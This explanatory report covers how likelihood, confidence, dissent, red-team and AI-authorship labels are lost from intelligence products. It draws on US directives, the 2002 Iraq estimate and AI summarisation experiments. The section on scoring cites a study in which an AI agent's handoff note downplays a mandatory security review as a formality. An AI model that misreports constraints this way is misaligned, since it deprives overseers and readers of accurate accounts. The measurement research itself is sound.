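# Keeping caveats, confidence levels and red-team labels attached to AI-generated intelligence analysis

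## What AI-generated intelligence products are and which labels they carry

An intelligence product is a written or graphic assessment that an intelligence agency issues to readers outside the team that made it. It may be an item in the president's daily briefing, an annotated satellite image or a long study of another country's missile forces. AI systems now help draft such products, and two American agencies have disclosed AI-generated ones.

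Most readers of an intelligence product cannot check its claims themselves, so analysts attach labels to the claims. A label is any statement about how to take a claim: how probable the event is, how good the evidence is, where the evidence came from, who disagrees, whether a passage deliberately argues an assigned position, or whether an AI system wrote it. Labels can be lost when an aide quotes one paragraph in a memo, a briefer reduces ten pages to two sentences, or another AI system summarises the memo. Label stripping is passing on a claim without a label it carried, whether deliberately or by accident. Most of the examples below come from the United States, which publishes its rules for intelligence analysis.

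### Who asks, who reads, and what the AI system does

*AI and Expertise*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe what they cannot and to interpret what it finds. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit sources who have access. A military planner cannot walk around an enemy's missile launchers, so satellites photograph them. The service then works out what the information means, and readers depend on the wording of its product to know how far to trust it.

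In the United States, the readers include the president, cabinet secretaries, military commanders, and members of Congress and their staff. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the spy agencies, leads the President's Daily Brief. It also houses the National Intelligence Council, an analytic group that brings together the agencies' views. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* reports that, according to two officials, the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the council, though a CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully" in its work. If the officials are right, fewer documents now present one agency's disagreement alongside another's judgment.

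Agencies call these readers customers. A customer may ask for an analysis, or an agency may start one on its own. AI adds another role, the requester, who asks the AI system for the analysis and may pass it on. Today the requester is usually an analyst inside an agency, but it could as easily be a policymaker's aide with access to the same system. In that case, no analyst sees the AI system's draft before its first reader does.

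The AI system's share of the work varies. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes intelligence out of satellite and aerial imagery, it sifts incoming data, detects objects and alerts collectors and analysts, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The CIA plans to have AI help with writing. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported a speech on 9 April 2026 in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" in its analytic platforms would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do the analysts' thinking. That boundary looks hard to maintain, because key judgments are a product's main conclusions and usually contain the words for likelihood and confidence, so a system that drafts them also proposes those labels.

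### The CIA's report and NGA's template

In the same speech, Ellis disclosed that the CIA had generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time. Defense One reported that this happened in 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a report written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it "fully autonomous".

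It is unclear how much can be inferred from those phrases. "Without human involvement" could describe a system that chose its own subject and sources, or one that filled in a standard form on command. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a weaker source than the others, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs the CIA's spies. If so, the report may have been a write-up of what a source had passed on, with no judgments and so little need for most of the labels below. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject or readers, or says whether it was labelled as AI-written. The CIA's director did not mention the report in his 30 June speech on the agency's technology, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026). He promised fast adoption of AI and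 "smart risks", and said that only people can decide which path to follow.

NGA had started earlier, and it did attach a notice. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a standard template that goes around every AI-generated product and bears the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the template includes a matrix showing which steps the machine carried out. Whitworth named two of them, exploitation (working out what the image shows) and dissemination of the result. An NGA spokesperson added that software generates the annotation automatically from the information in the product. Nobody at NGA has to remember to fill it in, but the annotation can only be as accurate as that information.

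Whitworth wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to have this knowledge so that they could "assess and possibly ask additional questions". He also suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to label its AI products routinely. These details come only from him and the spokesperson, since the agency would not release an image of the template or the full text of its disclosures. According to Whitworth, the template goes around the product, so a reader who copies a sentence or crops an image can leave the template behind without noticing.

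### A sample assessment

The labels are easier to define on an example. Country B is invented, and so is the assessment:

> **Country B: missile forces on the coast**
>
> *An AI system drafted this assessment.* Country B will likely (55–80%) move a second missile brigade to its coast within 60 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one imagery pass and one untested source. One office dissents. It reads the same imagery as preparation for an inland exercise and judges the move unlikely (20–45%). *The rest of this paragraph is a red-team argument for an assigned position, not the agency's judgment.* Country B means to attack. One brigade is enough to deter its neighbours, so a second makes sense only for a first strike, and Country B wants it in place before the storm season.

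Labels make up more than half of this text. Without them, the only claims left are that Country B will move a brigade and that it intends to attack. The agency made the first claim only with qualifications and didn't make the second.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable the agency judges an event to be. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the vocabulary for analytic products across the US intelligence agencies. A product that expresses likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms, and each term stands for a range of percentages.

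| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of probability terms. A product that mixes "likely" with "probable" must carry a disclaimer that the two mean the same. "Almost certain" covers a range of four percentage points, while "likely" covers 25, from 55% to 80%. The scale leaves out 0% and 100%, so it has no term for certainty.

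Confidence is how sound the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. ODNI bases it on the judgment's logic and evidence, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. Agencies commonly state it as high, moderate or low. Directive 203 does not define these levels or assign them percentages, and it mentions "high confidence" only as an example. It forbids products from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two.

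Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse, because in ordinary speech "I'm not confident that it will happen" means "I doubt it". In an intelligence product they are separate. For example, a fair die comes up six about 17% of the time, which is "very unlikely" on the directive's scale, and anyone who has examined the die can hold that judgment with high confidence.

Suppose two analysts both put the chance that Country B moves its brigade at 65% and write "likely". The first has found 20 comparable past situations, and the brigade moved in 13 of them. The second has found 200, and it moved in 130. Both then learn of five more cases, none of which involved a brigade moving. The first analyst's estimate falls to 13 out of 25, or 52%, which is only a "roughly even chance". The second's falls to 130 out of 205, or about 63%, which is still "likely". They started with the same likelihood,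 but the new evidence changed the first estimate much more. Real intelligence problems seldom provide such clear counts, and confidence also has to cover things that can't be counted, such as whether a source is lying.

In the Country B sample, "low confidence" means that the next satellite pass could shift the estimate out of its band in either direction, not that the move is improbable. A reader who sees both labels might prepare for the move while asking for another pass. A reader who sees only "likely" has no reason to wait for the pass, and one who sees only "low confidence" may do nothing.

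### Source description, dissent and red-team paragraphs

A source description sets out what a judgment rests on and what may be wrong with it. ODNI says it should cover factors such as the accuracy and completeness of the information, its age, the source's access, motives and possible bias, and the chance that an adversary staged what the source saw. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. In the sample, the source description is the clause about one imagery pass and one untested source, which explains the low confidence. It is useful to state this reason separately from the confidence level because a commander can fix a shortage of imagery by tasking a satellite, while checking an untested source may take months.

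AI can also be a source for an intelligence product rather than its author. Federal News Network reported that an ODNI standard from December 2024 covers how agencies must cite publicly and commercially available data, including AI-powered services. If a human analyst wrote an entire product but relied on an AI-powered commercial service, the product's source description would have to mention AI, whether or not the product carried a notice of AI authorship.

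A dissent is a statement that some analysts or agencies judge the matter differently. ODNI's Directive 203 does not use the word, but it requires that significant differences in judgment, for instance between two agencies, be "brought to the attention of customers". The directive prescribes no format, so a dissent may be a sentence in the text, a footnote or a box. In the sample it is a sentence with its own likelihood, so somebody who quotes only the dissent could mislead readers by reporting that the agency thinks the move unlikely.

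A red-team product is analysis that deliberately argues an assigned or contrarian position and is not the agency's own judgment. A red-team label marks such a product or a single paragraph of one. The name comes from war games in which a red team plays the enemy. In computer security, and often in writing about AI, red-teaming instead means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Directive 203 has no rule for red-team labels. Its closest requirement, which ODNI calls analysis of alternatives, is that a product should identify plausible rival hypotheses and assess them, including their assumptions and likelihood. A red-team paragraph makes one case as strongly as it can, without weighing alternatives. In the sample, it has no likelihood or confidence level of its own because nobody judged the claim.

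This makes the red-team label the most dangerous one to lose. The main judgment looks firmer than it is without its confidence level, but it is still the agency's judgment. An unlabelled red-team paragraph reads as a flat statement that Country B means to attack, which a person or an AI system wrote to persuade. An AI system can produce many such paragraphs on request, in much the same style as its other writing, so the style may give readers little warning.

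### The notice of AI authorship

The last label shows who or what made the text, which has no direct bearing on whether the claims are true. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives a reason for readers to care: AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, and generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. The label at least lets readers know to ask who checked the work.

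Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires that recipients be notified, "such as through a watermark", when they receive intelligence community data that the community's AI "produced or substantially influenced". Avril Haines signed the directive as Director of National Intelligence on 17 January 2025. The notification requirement does not apply where operational needs, the protection of sources and methods, or security considerations prevent notification. The same part of the directive keeps human personnel responsible for any analysis they derive from AI. Elsewhere, the directive calls for AI systems to be designed, where relevant, so that staff can meet the standards of Directive 203.

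The directive is a loose rule for keeping a label attached. It mentions a watermark only as an example, so a line of text would do. It also does not define "substantially influenced". An AI system that drafts the key judgments surely qualifies, but one that edits them for clarity may not. If the CIA builds AI into all its analytic platforms within two years, as Ellis expects, a broad reading would put the notice on almost every product, and it would no longer help readers tell products apart. NGA's matrix handles this better because it records which steps the machine carried out.

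The exceptions also mean that a reader cannot tell whether a product without a notice is the work of human analysts or AI work that falls under an exception. Most of the directive, including the duty to give notice, does not apply to free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everybody else. ODNI also does not make anyone in particular responsible for notifying recipients. The directive's long list of duties for agency heads includes auditing their AI and registering each model, but not notifying recipients.

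### Whether Directive 505 is still in force

Intelligence Community Directives 505 and 203 are probably still in force, at least for now. In July 2026 ODNI's *Policies* page still listed both, under a notice that all intelligence community policies were "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction".

The doubt comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June. It rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, together with "associated guidance". Directive 505's opening policy section aims to advance the older memorandum's goals, and its rules on risk management and impact assessments borrow that memorandum's content. So "associated guidance" could be read to include the whole directive.

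On balance, the new memorandum probably leaves Directive 505 in force. It never names the directive, and it orders the heads of intelligence agencies to update their policies, which implies that those policies stand until someone changes them. The directive's paragraph on notifying recipients does not refer to the older memorandum. The directive also claims authority from statutes, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* summarizes one statutory duty, which is to create and maintain policies on how the agencies acquire and use AI. That duty requires the Director to have some AI policy, but not to keep the paragraph on notifying recipients.

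The rules that replace the directive could easily omit the notice. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to tell recipients about AI authorship. It gave other bodies 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, and the agencies are to revise their own rules after that. ODNI was already drafting a framework in March, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) described its aim as speeding up adoption.

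The wording of a notice may also change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their official writing, except in statutory documents. If that extends to intelligence products, the line at the top of the Country B sample would attribute the product to an SI system, and software that searches documents for "AI" would miss it. NGA's label, "machine-generated", would not need to change.

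## How labels were removed from intelligence products in the past

Intelligence products lost labels long before AI systems helped to write them. Sometimes a person chooses to remove a label or not to attach one, which counts here as deliberate stripping even if the motive is innocent. Sometimes a rule requires the removal, usually to protect a source. Sometimes a writer shortening a text cuts the qualifier along with other words. The best-documented example is an American assessment of Iraq's weapons, because anyone can now compare the classified and public versions.

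### The 2002 estimate on Iraq and its public version

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint and most authoritative judgment on a question. On 1 October 2002, the National Intelligence Council issued a classified estimate on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Three days later, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force, the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, published an unclassified white paper on the same subject.

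*A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared the documents and found that "we judge" or "we assess" had disappeared from five key findings. Four such changes appear below, with wording from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. "BW" means biological weapons.

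| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| All WMD programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction … programs" | "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction … programs" |
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects … are active" | "All key aspects … are active" |
| Biological agents | "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |
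| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin …" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including mustard, sarin …" |

"We judge" marks a sentence as an inference, though it gives no likelihood or confidence level. Without it, "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" could just as well be a report of something an agent had seen in a warehouse. The shortened sentences are also grammatical, so readers had no sign that anything was missing.

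The sentence on chemical production changed in two ways. The white paper stated as fact that Iraq was making chemical weapons, but it added a "probably" to the list of agents that was not in the estimate. The Carnegie article, which criticizes the removal of qualifiers, omits this one by ending its quotation before "probably", and it calls the sentence unequivocal.

The white paper dropped a caveat from the estimate's sentence on chemical stocks. In the estimate, the sentence began "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile" ("CW" is chemical weapons) and put the stock at probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500. The white paper said "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents". It kept the word "probably" but left out the warning that there was little specific information, and its readers could not tell that the warning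 had been removed.

The estimate also contained a box of confidence levels, which the white paper omitted. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. They had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, whether he would attack the United States clandestinely, and whether he would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. The white paper left out those low-confidence judgments altogether, so it did not present them as firm, but it also did not tell readers that the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to take such risks unless he faced imminent attack. Some of this became public on 8 October, when the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee read a letter from Tenet at an open hearing.

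### How named dissents became "most analysts"

Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The estimate reported that most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and that the Department of Energy thought they probably were not. The white paper attributed the centrifuge view to "most intelligence specialists" and said that "some" believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. Its readers could see that there was disagreement, but not that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts worked, and the State Department's intelligence bureau.

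The phrase "most agencies" had already obscured the dissent in the classified estimate before anyone started on a public version. The Senate committee found that the majority included two agencies that mainly collect intelligence, one of them the forerunner of NGA. The four agencies that analyse intelligence from all sources were split two against two.

The estimate's main text judged that one type of Iraqi drone was probably meant to deliver biological agents. In a footnote, the US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed, arguing that the drone's small size suggested it was for reconnaissance. The white paper dropped the footnote and attributed the judgment to "most analysts". Attentive readers could infer from "most" that some analysts disagreed, but not that the dissent came from the service with primary responsibility for analysing drones, or why it disagreed.

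One change added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" after the white paper's sentence on biological agents and the means of delivering them. According to another part of the estimate, Iraq would probably attempt such attacks if it feared an imminent attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge, but the white paper's phrase did not include these conditions. A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who inserted the phrase.

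### Omissions that made the white paper less alarming

The Carnegie Endowment also listed omissions that arguably made the public version milder, so Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, overstated the case when he said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". The white paper left out a judgment that Iraq "probably has developed genetically engineered BW agents", covert purchases of equipment for making chemical weapons, and activity at suspected nuclear sites. It also omitted the view of most agencies that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme around December 1998, the upper estimate of 500 tons for chemical stocks, and the remark that Iraq had added much of that stock in the previous year.

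The drafters may have left some of these out to protect sources. Even so, the omissions suggest that they did not simply delete whatever weakened the case for war, since some of the omitted content would have strengthened it. The omitted labels were more one-sided, because removing "we judge", the references to thin evidence and the names of the dissenters all made the agencies look surer or more united than they were.

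### The officials' explanation

Work on the white paper began before senators requested the estimate in September 2002. The Senate committee traced the paper to a request in May, after a White House meeting, and John Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a July draft that supposedly summarised an estimate nobody had yet written. Once the estimate was written, the council's staff declassified the estimate's key judgments and used them as the white paper's own.

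The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, a senior analyst on the council, told committee staff that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" purely for stylistic reasons. He had not known whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name, and if it did not, "we" would refer to nobody. He read out a note from May in which he had called the request a "non-substantive suggestion". He also thought readers would understand from the heading "key judgments" that everything under it was an assessment.

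The note is decent evidence that nobody invented the explanation afterwards, but it only explains why the drafters avoided "we". A 1998 white paper on Iraq's weapons used "we" only once but hedged with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The 2002 drafters could have written "analysts judge", and elsewhere in the paper they did write "most analysts". A rule against "we" also wouldn't have required them to delete the statement that there was little specific information. The committee could not establish whether avoiding "we" was normal practice, because the agencies had not answered its request for other white papers. It concluded that eliminating the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

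Officials said the agency names were left out for security reasons. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, they said, it would know that this cover story was plausible. But the white paper itself reported that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so omitting the Department of Energy's name hid little from Iraq while withholding important information from American readers.

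If the intelligence officer's account is right, a harmless-looking style instruction made several assessments read as facts. An AI system told to avoid the first person could do the same throughout a product, unless the product's writers had built the qualifier into the claim itself. A later section covers this remedy.

### What Carnegie's forty caveats counted

In July 2003, four months after the invasion of Iraq, the government released extracts from the classified estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* (January 2004) counted forty distinct caveats or conditions on the intelligence judgments in those extracts, fifteen of them uses of "probably". According to the report, other publications and statements usually dropped these qualifications.

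Carnegie's count of forty caveats doesn't measure how many were deleted from the white paper, which kept some of its "probably"s, or how many the whole estimate contained. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the CIA's fuller release in June 2004 had text on only 14 of 93 pages, and all of it was already public except title pages and lists of names. Calculating a loss rate would require a count of the caveats that survived in each later document, which Carnegie did not give. The July 2003 extracts gave the public its first chance to check the white paper against its original, but they came too late to affect the vote or the decision to invade.

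### The Pentagon briefings on Iraq and al-Qaeda

People edited labels out of the white paper. In a second case from 2002, Pentagon staff presented a contrarian analysis that, according to the Defense Department's Inspector General, never had a clear label.

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which Douglas Feith led in 2002, uses intelligence but is not an intelligence agency. That summer, the deputy secretary of defense told two of its staff and one of his own assistants to look critically at the reporting on contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The office's *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) says their briefing showed how the contacts might look without the assumption that secular Baathists and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. A briefing based on a premise chosen to challenge the usual view is close to a red-team product.

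The slides, however, presented findings without qualification. One described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Another used the label "known contact" for an alleged meeting in Prague between Mohamed Atta, the leader of the 11 September hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. According to material released by Senator Carl Levin's office (2007), the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had disavowed any mature relationship. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Prague story came from a single source in contact with Czech intelligence, and that US agencies widely doubted it.

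The policy staff knew about the disagreement before they briefed the White House. They briefed the secretary of defense on 8 August and Tenet on 15 August. Between those briefings, a senior DIA analyst reviewed the 26 points in an underlying memo and disagreed with more than half. On 20 August the two sides met to discuss the disagreement. The CIA made small changes to one of its own papers and offered to record the policy staff's objections in footnotes. The policy staff declined, saying that a policy office should not footnote an intelligence product. In September they gave the briefing to the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, and the vice president's chief of staff, without setting out the agencies' objections.

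Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting Inspector General, presented his review to senators in February 2007. According to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008), he found the work lawful and authorised but "inappropriate", because not all of it clearly showed how it differed from the agencies' consensus, and some of it appeared as an intelligence product. He took no position on who was right about al-Qaeda, but said the presenters should have told decision-makers that there was a disagreement.

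The policy office replied that every version carried the words "draft" or "draft working papers". It added that the variance from the agencies' assessments was "inescapably obvious" to the people briefed, who included Tenet and already had those assessments. The Inspector General's draft had recommended that policy products state the agencies' consensus and the reasons for departing from it. The office argued that this would burden policy staff and discourage hard questions. Fox News reported that Feith called the finding of "inappropriate" but authorised activities "bizarre".

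"Draft" is the wrong label for red-team text because readers learn from it only that the text may change, not that it argues one side on purpose. A reader who sees "draft" on a slide about a "known contact" might expect better wording later, but has no reason to doubt the contact.

The claim that the variance was obvious is stronger than it may sound. The White House version included a slide headed "Fundamental Problems With How Intelligence Community Is Assessing Information", which the staff had removed from the version for Tenet. That slide made it clear that the agencies had not written the briefing. Gimble judged from the charts that the staff had presented their findings as facts, but he did not know what they had said in the room, and his team had not interviewed Hadley. So it is uncertain whether the briefing misled the people who attended. The slide criticised the agencies' methods,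 but the presentation left out the fact that analysts had rejected more than half of the underlying points.

The office's defence also works only for people who already know the other view. The following year somebody leaked a later report by the same office to *The Weekly Standard*, whose readers had not received the CIA's assessments. Vice President Cheney called the resulting article the "best source" on the relationship.

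### "Low confidence" after the 2025 strikes on Iran

A label can also mislead when officials attach it to one claim but not to a competing one. In June 2025 news organisations reported a preliminary DIA assessment that American air strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. President Trump had said that the strikes "obliterated" the sites. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth correctly said at a press briefing that the DIA had only low confidence in its assessment. He also cited a statement by CIA Director John Ratcliffe that the strikes had severely damaged the programme and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In that statement, Ratcliffe described the source of the new intelligence as historically reliable but gave no confidence level.

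The public comparison therefore lacked the CIA's confidence level. Neither Ratcliffe's statement nor Hegseth gave one, though the agency may not have assigned one. Somebody who knew the convention could have noticed that only the DIA's assessment came with a level. Most listeners probably heard "low confidence" as "probably wrong", although the damage could also have been smaller than the DIA first thought.

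### Removal that the rules require

Intelligence Community Directive 206, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to attach numbered source notes to the products it covers and describe the quality of their sources. If an agency intends to release such a product publicly, the directive requires it to remove the sourcing information first. The obvious reason is to protect sources, since a good description of a source's access may be enough to identify them.

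If an agency published the Country B sample, it would have to cut the clause about one imagery pass and one untested source. "We have low confidence in this judgment" could stay, but without the reason for it. The public would know the estimate was weak but not whether another satellite pass would strengthen it.

The rule is less strict for readers inside government. An agency that downgrades a report to a lower classification should keep its sourcing, modify it where necessary, and remove it only if modification is not enough. Some reports include a tearline, a part written for separate release to readers with lower clearance. The source notes go after the main body and before the tearline, so a reader who receives only the tearline doesn't get them.

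The directive does not require the shorter version to include a notice that anything is missing, but the rule is public and applies generally, so a reader who knows it can expect the omission. The agency must also keep the fully sourced product on record, along with the downgraded and tearline versions, so somebody with the right clearance can restore the label. The removal rule covers only sourcing, so it gives no grounds for deleting a likelihood, a confidence level or a dissent. The directive could not have governed the 2002 white paper, because it replaced a directive from 2007.

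### Labels lost through shortening

Qualifiers can be lost even when no rule requires it and no one has a motive to remove them. People who wrote about the Iraq white paper were looking for lost qualifiers, yet they dropped a few themselves. The Carnegie Endowment counted its forty caveats in "declassified excerpts", but a highlighted sentence on the same page credits them to "the declassified NIE", as though the whole estimate had been available. The Los Angeles Times quoted the estimate's "at least 100 metric tons" of chemical agents in its main text but left out "possibly as much as 500". In both cases, readers could notice the omission because the fuller wording appeared elsewhere on the page or in a box beside the article. Readers who saw only the shorter wording could not have known that anything was missing. Experiments now measure how often people and AI systems drop qualifiers when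 they summarise a text.

It can be hard to tell from the finished text alone whether a label was lost through attrition or deliberately stripped. UN weapons inspectors had calculated that Iraq had the capacity to make about three times the 8,500 litres of anthrax it had declared. Their chief, Hans Blix, treated the existence of more anthrax as an open question and warned the Security Council against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he did not rule it out. President Bush told the public that the inspectors had concluded that Iraq "had likely produced two to four times" the amount of biological agents it had admitted to. A calculation of what Iraq could have made had become an estimate of what it probably did make. A speechwriter may have made the change on purpose, or may have compressed a long technical passage without noticing the difference between "could have" and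 "likely". Listeners could not have detected the change in either case, because the sentence still contained a likelihood term, although it was the wrong one.

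## Measuring how many labels survive quoting and summarising

The label survival rate is the share of excerpts or summaries in which a given label is still present and correct. Nobody appears to have published one for intelligence products, but researchers have tested how AI systems shorten or rewrite scientific findings, medical reports and news. An intelligence agency could use their methods and avoid some of their mistakes.

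### Choosing products and setting limits

An agency could begin with 40 short products on varied subjects and list the labels in each. Declassified products are realistic, but an AI model may have read them, or commentary on them, during training and could restore a label from memory. Invented products like the Country B sample avoid this. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) used made-up facts for the same reason when testing how well AI models pass messages to one another.

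The agency would then give each product to several people and several AI models, and ask them to turn it into the kinds of text used at work, such as one slide, or three sentences for a briefer to read out. The people should include aides and briefers, who do this every day. The request shouldn't mention labels, because anyone who knows what the test is about will take care to keep them.

Length limits for the summaries have to be tight enough that the model must leave something out. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether AI models keep a caveat when they compress notes for later use. The first attempt gave a model one short note at a time and found no loss. The notes averaged 60 characters and the "compressed" versions averaged 90, so the model had no need to cut anything. Later rounds limited the model to 25 or 12 words for eight notes, and at 12 words it usually dropped the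 claim itself. The same products could therefore show almost perfect label survival or almost none, depending on the limit, so several limits are worth testing.

### Scoring the excerpts

For each label, a scorer chooses between kept, weakened, lost and reversed. With the Country B sample, the scores might look like this:

| Label | Kept | Weakened | Lost | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "will probably move" | "could move" | "will move" | "is unlikely to move" |
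| Confidence level | "low confidence" | "some uncertainty remains" | no mention | "high confidence" |
| Source description | "one imagery pass and one untested source" | "limited reporting" | no mention | "several reliable sources" |
| Dissent | "one office judges the move unlikely" | "most analysts agree" | no mention | "all offices agree" |
| Red-team label | "a red-team argument is that Country B means to attack" | "some argue that Country B means to attack" | "Country B means to attack" | "the agency judges that Country B means to attack" |
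| AI authorship | "an AI system drafted this" | "analysts used software tools" | no mention | "analysts wrote this" |

Only labels scored "kept" count towards the survival rate. The agency should still report the shares for the other three outcomes, because a reversed label does more harm than a missing one.

"Weakened" needs its own column because a label can stay visible but no longer affect what the reader does. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that hand work to one another. In one example, a reviewer notes that nobody may send a document before a security review. The handoff note mentions the review but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. A search for the word "review" would have found it in every version. By the same standard, the phrase "most analysts" in the 2002 Iraq white paper was a weakened dissent.

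A summary can also keep a label but attach it to the wrong claim. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes this risk for AI systems made of several parts. For example, a slide might read "One office judges the move unlikely, with low confidence" when "low confidence" originally described the main judgment, not that office's dissent. The scorer should mark the main judgment's confidence level as lost and record the misplaced one as an error.

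The survival rate should count only excerpts that contain the claim, because an excerpt that omits the claim hasn't stripped its label. In the 25-word test, when Claude Haiku 4.5 received caveats as bracketed asides, it kept the caveat in 21% of cases, stored the claim as a bare fact in 28% and dropped the claim in about half. Counting only the cases where the claim survived raises the caveat's survival rate from 21% to about 43%, which is the relevant figure for somebody who sees the claim on a slide.

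Scoring works best in two stages. First, a reader who has only the excerpt records the likelihood, confidence level and any other labels it gives for the claim. Then someone else compares those answers with the list of original labels. The first reader works without the original because someone who has just read it may see a label in the excerpt that isn't there.

Counting hedging words with software takes less work but is unreliable. Kwon's word counter recorded a loss when "(unconfirmed)" had only been reworded as "pending confirmation". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that AI summaries of Japanese video transcripts had a lower rate of conversational hedges and a higher rate of formal ones. Anyone counting only the formal hedges would have concluded that the summaries expressed more doubt than the videos.

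An AI model can judge whether labels survive if people check a sample of its answers. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) offers six ready-made questions, such as whether a summary omits hedges like "may" or turns a hypothesis into an established fact. *Where did you get that?* (2025), which deals with summaries for analysts, lets human scorers answer "unclear" so they don't have to guess. Storing the raw answers is also important. Kwon's AI reader often replied in a broken format when a note still contained two caveats, and the software recorded those notes as having none. The bug affected 6% of trials and raised the apparent advantage of one way of writing caveats from 4.0 to 9.3 percentage points.

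### What 130 out of 200 means

Suppose the agency collects 200 excerpts that contain the claim, and 130 of them keep its confidence level. The survival rate is 65%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.65 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) = 0.65 ± 0.066

or 6.6 percentage points either way, from about 58% to 72%. Halving the interval would take four times as many excerpts.

The formula assumes that the 200 excerpts are independent, which they are not if they come from a handful of products. Excerpts of the same product may nearly all lose its confidence level if it is in a footnote, or nearly all keep it if it is prominent. Suppose the agency takes 20 excerpts from each of 10 products, and the correlation between excerpts of the same product is 0.2. The correction is to multiply the variance by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8. This widens the interval to about 14.5 points either way, as if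 the agency had collected only 42 independent excerpts. With 5 excerpts from each of 40 products, the interval would be about 8.9 points either way. Adding products therefore narrows the interval more than adding excerpts of the same ones.

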